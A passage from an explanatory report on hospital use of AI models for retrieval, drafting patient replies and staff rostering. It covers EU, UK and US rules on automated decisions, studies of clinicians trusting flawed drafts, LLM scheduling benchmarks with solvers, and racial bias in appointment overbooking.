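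These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

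Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. A hospital that signs a three-year contract at the end of 2026 will still be using the product when the duties begin, so it should ask now who will meet them. The European Union already requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which is a weaker version of the original duty.

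### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or legislation that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

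In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while the lender made the decision.

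The Court disagreed and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

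The ruling matters to any organisation whose staff nearly always follow a machine's score, but it doesn't define how much reliance counts as "strong". The case involved two separate companies, so lawyers can argue over whether the ruling covers a hospital that both calculates a score and acts on it. The gap that worried the Court is smaller there, because the hospital can answer questions about both. Even so, if consultants kept the assistant's order in 98 out of 100 logged cases (an illustrative figure), the hospital would find it harder to show that they were making the decisions, and it would need other evidence that they had read the referrals.

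The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most lawful grounds, if they tell people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. UK courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, though they may take it into account.

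The looser rule makes little difference to decisions about patients, because the UK kept tight limits on automated decisions that use health data. It makes more difference to rosters, unless the assistant uses sickness records.

### Workers who get their shifts from an app

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the contract or account of someone who works through a digital labour platform, such as a courier or driver. The same rule covers any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons for these decisions, and the worker can ask for a review. Platforms can still allocate shifts automatically, but they must disclose how their systems work and have people oversee the effects.

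EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, and the exact duties depend on each country's legislation. A hospital's own nurses aren't platform workers. But if the hospital fills empty night shifts through an agency's app, the agency may count as a platform. If it does, it couldn't let software block a nurse's account after three cancellations. The hospital should check that its own ratings of agency nurses don't trigger an automatic block.

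### California and Colorado

In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), the bill would bar employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline someone. If an automated system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, and the employee could ask to see the data behind it.

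SB 947 then went to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until 30 September to act on it (Nair, 2026, *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act' Heads to Newsom's Desk*). He had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, as overbroad. SB 7 would also have limited the use of AI in scheduling, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. Employers should check the outcome and final wording of SB 947 in the state's official records before relying on it.

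California also has rules that don't depend on that bill. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* records that the state finalised two sets in 2025, one on AI and employment discrimination and one from its privacy agency on automated decisions. The privacy agency's rules cover significant decisions about people, including healthcare and work allocation, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, mainly by giving notice, explaining the logic on request and, in some cases, offering an opt-out. Non-profit hospitals are generally outside the privacy law behind these rules.

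Colorado's law covers tools that leave the decision to a person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that SB 26-189, signed in May, replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act had taken effect. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment and healthcare among the areas covered, and recommendations among the outputs. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) summarises the duties as disclosure, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. A tool might therefore fall outside California's privacy rules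 because a manager thinks carefully about its recommendations before following them, but still be covered by Colorado's law.

### Three uses in the hospital

If a ward manager has finished the roster and asks the assistant to draft the notice to staff, the task is probably outside Annex III in the EU, because the assistant isn't deciding anything about the nurses. If it is inside, the exemption for improving finished human work should cover it. The European Commission exempts a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have settled the ratings. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply either, but the rest of data protection law does, so the notice shouldn't mention why a nurse is on sick leave. The position changes if the assistant also swaps two nurses to fill a gap on Thursday night while writing the notice, because it is then making a decision about them.

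Now suppose the assistant recommends shifts using each nurse's lateness, sickness and record of turning down extra work. This closely resembles the retailer's scheduler, so it would be high-risk under the AI Act. The exemption doesn't apply because the assistant profiles the nurses, and the manager's approval doesn't change the classification. Article 22 could also apply if the manager accepts the recommendations without thinking and the effect on a nurse is significant. One unwanted shift probably isn't significant, but losing several months of extra pay for nights might be.

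The hospital could use such a system lawfully if it met all the duties. During early deployment, though, it would do better to treat the use as if it failed the legal test, because it can get most of the benefit without the behavioural data. There is a much stronger case that an assistant falls outside Annex III if it proposes a roster from availability, qualifications and the rules on rest periods. The manager should still check who gets the worst shifts, because availability can reflect religion or childcare, and discrimination law applies however the software is classified.

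Ranking cardiology referrals is the hardest of the three to classify. Point 5(d) covers emergency triage, and a routine referral isn't an emergency. Point 5(a) may apply to a public hospital, but the European Commission gives no example about routine referrals. In its closest example, it classifies a system that prioritises scarce home-care hours among people already eligible as high-risk, because the order affects their access to care. The same reasoning fits a queue in which low-ranked patients wait for months, though a hospital could argue that every referred patient will be seen, so the ranking affects only when they are seen. If point 5(a) does apply, the exemption is almost certainly unavailable, because judging how urgently someone needs a cardiologist means evaluating their health. Software that infers urgency from symptoms may also be a medical device, which has separate approval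 rules.

Under EU and UK data protection law, the hospital would need explicit consent or specific legislation before letting the assistant set the order of patients alone, because a long delay could significantly affect a seriously ill patient and the ranking uses health data. If a consultant sets the order after reading the letters, that restriction doesn't apply.

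## Retrieval and drafting, and how they turn into decision support

Organisations usually start with retrieval and drafting. In both roles the assistant needs only read access, and a person still chooses and acts. Checking the output also tends to take less time than producing it, since a clerk can read a letter faster than write one.

These advantages last only while someone checks the assistant's output and a person makes the decision before the assistant drafts anything. If a clerk has already chosen a date, the letter confirming it contains no new decision. But a patient may write to ask whether her chest pain matters, and any useful reply has to tell her whether to come in. If the assistant drafts that reply before a doctor has considered the question, it is doing decision support.

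### How retrieval works and fails

Suppose a clerk asks how much notice the hospital must give before it moves a clinic appointment. The software has already cut the hospital's policies into passages, often of a few hundred words each, and indexed them. It then takes three steps:

1. It searches the index for passages that resemble the question in wording, in meaning or in both.
2. It selects the few best matches and gives them to the language model along with the question.
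3. The model writes an answer from those passages, ideally with a link to each.

The model usually sees only the selected passages, so it can't make up for a bad search. If the search finds the right passage 95 times in 100 and the model reports it correctly 98 times in 100 (illustrative figures), about 7 answers in 100 will be wrong. Retrieval fails in four common ways:

| Failure | Example | Does opening the source reveal it? |
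|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | The answer gives two weeks, from the 2024 policy, but the 2026 policy requires three | Only if the page shows its date or that a newer version exists |
| Wrong passage | The answer gives the notice period for changing a nurse's shift | Usually, if the clerk reads the heading |
| Missing exception | The answer gives three weeks, but an appendix requires four for patients who need transport | No, because the quoted passage is correct |
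| Invented answer | The policies don't cover video clinics, and the model supplies a plausible "five working days" | Yes, because no passage contains the rule |

A missing exception is the hardest of these to catch. The clerk follows the link, finds the rule exactly as quoted and has no reason to look in the appendix. The hospital can prevent some of these errors by removing old policies from the index and putting each exception next to its rule.

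Accuracy figures from another organisation are a poor guide, because the error rate depends on how many old versions and scattered exceptions the hospital's files contain. The hospital can estimate its error rate by asking the assistant 100 questions that a policy officer has already checked against the policies, including some that the policies don't answer. Even if all 100 answers are right, the true error rate could be about 3 per cent.

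### Drafted replies to patients

Much of the research on drafting comes from American health systems, where patients write to their doctors through online portals and software drafts replies for the doctors to edit. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an early simulation, run in Boston in 2023. The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to invent 100 cancer patients with questions about their symptoms, and an oncologist corrected the cases. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's replies until they considered them fit to send.

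In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 per cent), the doctors thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the case wrong or failed to convey it. In 77 per cent of cases, the doctors still felt the drafts made them more efficient.

The drafts also changed what the doctors told patients. Replies the doctors wrote unaided averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. In content, the edited replies were closer to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in and more likely to explain self-care.

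Doctors who answered the same message by hand rarely covered the same points. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own, though the gain in consistency could be welcome. The 7.1 per cent figure comes from a study of six doctors, invented patients and a 2023 model, so it isn't an error rate for current products. But doctors using newer models may well have the same tendency to keep what the draft says.

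A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies, four of which contained significant errors:

- a misspelt medicine name;
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
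- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65 per cent of the doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

The researchers suggest that the many correct drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors might miss even more in everyday work, where serious errors are probably rarer than four in 18. But doctors might take more care when a real patient is waiting for the reply, and a simulation can't test this.

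People can remove many errors from other kinds of draft by checking them. *For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken consultations into clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes made by speech recognition. But in a simulation the review also cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

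### Whether drafts save time

In live use, staff have ignored most drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them pilots in working clinics. In a pilot by English and colleagues, staff used 12 per cent of 21,323 drafts. In one by Garcia and colleagues, 162 staff used 20 per cent on average. Afshar and colleagues recorded 17.5 per cent, rising to 35.8 per cent in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing.

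The pilots that timed staff found no clear time saving. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Garcia and colleagues saw no change in the time spent reading, writing or acting on messages, though staff reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, likewise found inconsistent savings in measured time, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. That relief matters to an overworked clinic, but the hospital shouldn't count it as hours saved in a business case.

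Part of the problem is unneeded drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4 per cent of their drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply. If staff spend 15 seconds reading each draft and use one in five, each draft they use must save more than 75 seconds for the hospital to gain any time. Producing drafts only on request would avoid much of this reading time.

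More recent results are mixed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-written replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, lists the faults as excessive length, skipped follow-up questions and irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A comparison of texts is less direct evidence about time than the pilots' timings, but it helps to explain them.

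Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, found large differences in draft quality between systems. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need much less editing. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. Low use in the earlier pilots may therefore reflect weak drafts, which better systems can improve on, but staff may also check better drafts less carefully.

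Appointment letters are an easier case than medical advice because they are short and the clerk already knows what they should contain. The hospital could time clerks from opening a case to sending the letter, with and without drafts, and count the drafts they throw away.

### Four ways a summary steers a decision

Suppose a family doctor refers a 58-year-old woman to cardiology. The two-page letter describes three months of palpitations, a normal heart tracing and well-controlled blood pressure. Near the end, it mentions that she fainted once while climbing stairs. The assistant summarises the letter for the consultant: "Three months of palpitations. Normal heart tracing, blood pressure controlled. Suitable for a routine appointment."

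The omission does the most damage because fainting during exertion can be a sign of dangerous heart disease, so it could affect how soon the hospital sees her. The consultant can't find the omission by checking the summary's facts against the letter, since they all match. *For the record* explains that omissions in a draft may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply that overlooked the child's diabetic emergency.

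The order of the facts can also mislead. If the summary mentioned the fainting last, after two reassuring findings, a consultant skimming 40 referrals might decide on a routine appointment before reaching it. This effect is plausible, but neither simulation varied the order, so they can't show how strong it is.

A draft that says "Suitable for a routine appointment" also gives the consultant a default answer, which they can let stand instead of choosing an urgency themselves. The replies in Boston show that much of a draft can survive editing, even when experienced doctors have already answered the same messages on their own.

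Disagreeing with the summary also takes more effort than accepting it. The consultant can accept it in a few seconds but needs perhaps three minutes to read the letter, or two hours for 40 referrals. Doctors in the live pilots could disagree more easily, by ignoring the draft and typing a short reply. That may partly explain why they used so few drafts, while the doctors in the simulation, whose task was to review and edit, sent so many faulty ones.

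Deleting the sentence about a routine appointment would remove the default answer. But the summary would still omit the fainting, and reading the letter would take just as long, so the summary could influence the consultant's decision without recommending anything.

### Where informing becomes recommending

No summary is entirely neutral, and even a list of search results has to put something first. Whether an assistant informs or recommends therefore depends on how people use its output as well as on what the output contains. The assistant is informing when the consultant reads the letter, forms a view and then uses the summary to find a detail again. If the consultant reads only the summary, the assistant has chosen the facts behind the decision, and the hospital should treat this as decision support whatever the vendor calls it. The European Commission's exemption for summaries of medical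 reports depends on the same distinction.

Experiments on older kinds of automation suggest that it matters whether a machine only analyses a situation or also chooses what to do. One meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments on tasks such as flying aircraft and controlling industrial processes. It measured how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. The researchers attribute this to people staying more aware of what is going on when they choose actions themselves.

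The −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and most participants across all 18 experiments were students. The experiments also tested complete breakdowns, which an operator can see, whereas a wrong recommendation from an assistant looks like a right one. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour apply here too, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The results still give the hospital a reason to be careful when an assistant starts to propose choices.

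*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a clerk does with a recommendation.

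The combination fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but came out ahead by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

The result for creative tasks does not justify using AI for all drafting. A letter confirming a chosen date involves no further decision, but a reply to a worried patient is an open-ended text that also includes a choice between fixed options, such as coming in today or waiting. The errors in the harmful Boston drafts were mainly in that choice.

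Relative skill mattered even more. When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A new clerk may therefore be a weak check on an assistant that knows the booking rules better than they do.

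In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They drew on 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This gives some support to having a clerk choose the date and an assistant write the letter, but the researchers warn that the link may not be causal.

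AI agents searched the literature and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages poorly predict results at any one workplace. If a person working with the AI scores lower than the AI alone, that doesn't show that the hospital should remove the person, because the experiments scored performance on a set task. The clerk may also hear that the patient is breathless, or have to answer for the outcome.

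### Working rules for the first uses

The simplest precaution is for a person to decide before asking for a draft. The clerk picks the date and then asks for the letter. A doctor answering a patient first selects "come in today", "book an appointment" or "manage at home", and the assistant writes a reply based on that choice. The assistant can find and quote parts of a cardiology referral letter, but the consultant still reads the letter before setting the urgency.

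Every factual claim in an answer or summary should link to the passage it came from, with the document's date beside it. These links help staff catch invented answers and wrong passages, but they don't expose omissions. To catch omissions, the hospital can give the assistant a fixed list of items to look for in every referral, such as fainting, chest pain and breathlessness. The assistant must fill in each item with a quotation or "not found". A consultant who sees "fainting: not found" shouldn't conclude that the patient hasn't fainted, because the assistant may have missed the sentence or the family doctor may not have asked.

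"Not found" should also be an acceptable answer to a question about policy. If the policies don't cover video clinics, the assistant should say that it found no rule and name the person responsible for the policy. The hospital can check this with test questions that the policies don't answer. An assistant that gives this reply too often will send staff back to searching by hand, so the hospital should also count how often it misses a rule that exists.

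A person should send every message the assistant drafts, and the hospital should enforce this by giving the assistant no permission to send. If patients can question the assistant directly, nobody at the hospital sees a misstated policy before patients rely on it.

Finally, a supervisor should sample the drafts that staff send unedited, because the log doesn't show whether staff read a draft and found nothing to change or sent it unread. The supervisor has to compare each sampled draft with the original records, since checking it against the assistant's own summary would miss anything the summary left out. If 2 per cent of unedited drafts contain an error (an illustrative rate), a random sample of 60 has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance.

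## Scheduling: calendars, appointments and staff rosters

A clerk can check an appointment letter by reading it once, but a schedule is harder to check because two entries can each look right and still break a rule together. How much that matters depends on what the assistant is scheduling.

Internal meetings are the lowest-stakes bookings because they are usually easy to rebook, so the assistant can book them on its own. The hospital should still list which meetings the assistant may change, because some affect patients but look like any other calendar entry. For example, moving the weekly meeting where cancer specialists agree on treatments could delay someone's care.

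Mistakes in patient bookings do more harm, so the assistant prepares each booking or change and a clerk approves it.

Mistakes matter more in staff rosters than in calendars or appointments. One error can leave a ward short of staff, and correcting one nurse's shift usually means changing another's. In early deployment, the assistant should only help propose a roster, and the ward manager should choose and publish it.

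### A small nurse roster

A hard constraint is a rule that a schedule must not break, such as a minimum rest period. A soft constraint is a preference that a schedule may break, but with a penalty. A schedule is feasible if it breaks no hard constraints, even if it breaks many soft ones.

Suppose a ward needs one nurse on the early shift (07:00 to 15:00) and one on the late shift (14:00 to 22:00) on both Monday and Tuesday. Amara, Ben and Chloe are the only nurses. There are four hard constraints:

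- every shift has one nurse;
- nobody works two shifts in a day;
- every nurse has at least 11 hours' rest between shifts;
- Ben is on leave on Tuesday.

The manager also sets a penalty for ignoring each preference. Ben would rather not work late shifts (1 point per shift), Chloe would rather not work two late shifts (2 points), and Amara has trouble finding childcare on Tuesday evening (3 points).

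| | Monday early | Monday late | Tuesday early | Tuesday late | Penalty | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster 1 | Ben | Amara | Amara | Chloe | 0 | No |
| Roster 2 | Amara | Ben | Amara | Chloe | 1 | Yes |
| Roster 3 | Ben | Chloe | Amara | Chloe | 2 | Yes |

Roster 1 satisfies every preference, but Amara finishes at 22:00 on Monday and starts at 07:00 on Tuesday. That leaves 9 hours between shifts, which breaks the 11-hour rule. Swapping Amara and Ben on Monday gives Roster 2, the best feasible roster.

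A manager can find Roster 2 by trial and error. But if each of 25 nurses can work one of three shifts or have the day off, there are more than a million billion ways to fill a single day.

Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write this kind of problem as:

minimise f(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j

Here *x* is the roster, *f* is any basic cost such as agency pay, *vᵢ* measures how far the roster breaks preference *i*, *wᵢ* is the weight of that preference, and each *hⱼ* is a hard constraint. They also describe an alternative that ranks preferences in tiers, so that no gain in a lower tier can make up for a loss in a higher one. With weights, sparing Ben four late shifts is worth more than Amara's Tuesday evening. If Amara's childcare is in a higher tier, it comes first however many late shifts Ben has to work. The manager should choose the method and set the weights,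 because both are judgements about whose needs come first.

### How language models do without a solver

Language models often break hard constraints when they have to produce a schedule by themselves. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,132 problems in ordinary language, including factory schedules, university timetables and nurse rosters. The models had to write out a complete schedule without a solver, a program that searches systematically for the best schedule within a set of constraints. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, produced a feasible schedule in 55.9 per cent of cases. The average across all the models was 15.2 per cent.

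Results on nurse rosters fell sharply as the rosters got harder. On one group, taken from an international competition and covering 28 days and between 10 and 50 staff, the models averaged 97.0 per cent on the easy rosters, 62.4 per cent on the medium ones and 1.7 per cent on the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved none of the 18 hard rosters. On another group, which covered one week for 25 nurses, GPT-5.5 succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time, while six of the models never did. A hospital that tries an assistant on its smallest ward could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would handle harder rosters.

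A feasible schedule can still be a bad one. On 470 plainly worded problems, GPT-5.5's feasible schedules scored a median of 4.3 per cent worse than the best known, but a mean of 747 per cent worse because a few were terrible.

In another test on those 470 problems, Sharma and Sharma changed only the order of the constraints. In five of the thirteen models, the rate of violations shifted by more than random variation would explain. GPT-5.5's typical result didn't change, but its feasibility fell from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent when they varied the order, names and wording together. So two managers could describe the same ward correctly in different ways and get rosters of different quality.

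The conditions probably held the models back. They ran on default settings at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word, and had one attempt at each problem. The researchers told them not to write out any reasoning. They also generated the problems from templates, so the language was more regular than a manager's emails. The results are weak evidence of how an assistant would perform if it could reason at length or use software.

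### What a solver adds

Goel and colleagues gave a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, extra room for reasoning on 15 nurse rosters. When it answered directly, it still failed on 13, either breaking a hard constraint or producing no roster. When it wrote code for a solver, all 15 rosters were feasible. Nine were the best possible, and the other six were within two penalty points of the best.

Access to a solver isn't enough for every model, though. In a smaller trial in *SCHEDBench*, nine of the models, not including GPT-5.5, wrote solver code for the competition rosters. Their average feasibility was about 24 per cent, compared with 63 per cent when they answered directly. The two experiments used different models and rosters, so a hospital can't assume that its own product will match the better result.

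In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, the same researchers, Sharma and Sharma (2026), found a similar spread on 300 factory and project schedules. Writing solver code helped ten of thirteen models and harmed three, with changes ranging from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 52. They then replaced open-ended code with a small language of seven statements, such as one that puts task A before task B. With this language, the share of feasible schedules from Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small model, rose from 21.7 to 55.3 per cent.

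The seven-statement test included no rosters, but the same approach should work for them. A hospital could have the assistant fill in a form with fields for the nurse, date, shift and kind of request. That leaves fewer ways to go wrong than having the assistant write a program from scratch every month.

### Dividing the work

The solver should do the searching, and the model should only describe the problem. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* after testing three models on 100 kinds of problem. When they also asked the models to make the search faster, the median speed gain was only 3 to 12 per cent. The weakest model's share of correct answers with a solver fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent because it added unverified shortcuts.

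For a ward roster, the work could go as follows:

1. The manager gives the assistant the month's leave, requests and staffing needs, and the assistant turns each one into a constraint.
2. The manager confirms every constraint and whether it is hard or soft.
3. The solver builds the roster.
4. A separate program checks the roster against the hospital's own rules.
5. The manager reviews the roster, changes it if necessary and publishes it.

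The second step works only if the manager can understand what they are confirming. An example such as "After a late shift that ends at 22:00, a nurse can't start before 09:00" will help most managers, whereas a line of code won't.

Sometimes no roster can satisfy every hard constraint. *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) describes software that turned some hard constraints into soft ones, one after another, until the solver could produce a schedule. The finished schedules broke none of the hard constraints the researchers had gathered in interviews, so the method can work. But a hospital shouldn't let software relax a rest rule to fill a shift. The manager should see which constraints conflict, then decide whether to call an agency or close some beds.

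### How a wrong constraint gets through

Suppose the assistant misreads the rest rule and requires 11 hours between the *start* of one shift and the *start* of the next. Monday's late shift starts at 14:00 and Tuesday's early shift starts 17 hours later, so Roster 1 now appears to break no rules. Its penalty is also zero, so the solver returns it as the best roster, which is correct for the problem it was given.

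If the checking program uses the assistant's version of the rule, it passes the roster too. To catch the error, it needs independently written rules that measure Amara's rest from 22:00. Sharma and Sharma took this precaution in their solver experiments, checking every schedule against the original problem and ignoring the solver's report of success.

Such errors are fairly common. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.3-Codex wrote solver code, about one in nine of the answers it returned failed an independent check. Across all three models, twelve kinds of problem accounted for most of the answers that contradicted a correct version of the problem. The researchers examined these twelve kinds and found that every error was a mistranslation. In 38 per cent of cases, the model had silently dropped one or two of the constraints in the text.

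*OptArgus* (2026) catalogues other mistakes, including misread rules, omitted constraints that the text only implies, and reversed limits. "At most three nights in a row", for example, could become "at least three". A wrong constraint can also make a solvable problem look impossible. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) records nine errors that produced no error message, seven of which had this effect. A manager who sees "no feasible roster" should check the constraints before paying for agency staff.

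The hospital can avoid many of these errors by having a specialist write the permanent rules once and test them. The assistant then translates only what changes from month to month, such as Ben's leave. It could still enter the wrong Tuesday, so the manager has to confirm each item.

### When an efficient schedule is unfair

A solver optimising for a goal that sounds neutral can put most of the inconvenience on one group. Clinics often book two patients into one slot because some patients don't turn up. Scheduling software can predict who is likely to miss an appointment and put those patients into the double-booked slot or the one after it. This keeps doctors busy, but if everyone attends, the patients in those slots have to wait.

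*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large American specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. It found that leading scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than other patients. The methods minimised a weighted total of patients' waiting, the doctor's idle time and overtime, regardless of which patients waited.

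An invented example shows how this happens. Patients in group A keep 90 per cent of their appointments, and patients in group B keep 60 per cent. A clinic has four half-hour slots for two patients from group A and three from group B, so one slot must take two people. If a minute of waiting is as bad as a minute of idle time or overtime, the best schedule is the first one below.

| | Cheapest schedule | Fairer schedule |
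|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Group A | Group B |
| 09:30 | Group A | Group A |
| 10:00 | Two from group B | Two from group B |
| 10:30 | Group B | Group A |
| Average wait, group A | 0 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average wait, group B | 9.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Expected overtime | 6.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

In the cheapest schedule, the probability that both patients booked for 10:00 turn up is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. One of them then waits 30 minutes, which adds an expected 10.8 minutes of waiting. If the 10:30 patient also comes, she waits 30 minutes too, adding 0.36 × 0.6 × 30, or about 6.5 minutes. On average, 1.8 of the three group B patients attend, so the average wait per attending patient is about 9.6 minutes. Nobody in group A waits. Since only people who turn up can wait, the delays caused by planning for missed appointments fall on the group B patients who keep theirs.

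To remedy this, Samorani and colleagues propose a "race-aware" method, which changes the goal to minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. In the invented clinic, this produces the fairer schedule, which almost closes the gap but raises the total cost by 23 per cent. The increase was far smaller in the real clinic, perhaps because a longer list of patients allows more arrangements.

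Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, compare this remedy with three others, using the results from the clinic:

| Method | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Stop predicting who will attend | None | 14% |
| Remove social and economic data from the prediction | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
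| Minimise the wait of the racial group likely to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode and employment status still left a gap between racial groups, because patients' past attendance also correlates with race. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race in scheduling leaves the existing inequality in place, though they acknowledge that the law differs between countries and uses. Some people will object to using race at all. A hospital that can't or won't use it in scheduling can still check whether waiting times differ between groups, if it may lawfully hold the data.

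It can also deal with the reasons for missed appointments. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris gives the example of patients who can't get transport and then wait longer because the software predicts they won't come. Arranging a lift might help such a patient more than a better slot would.

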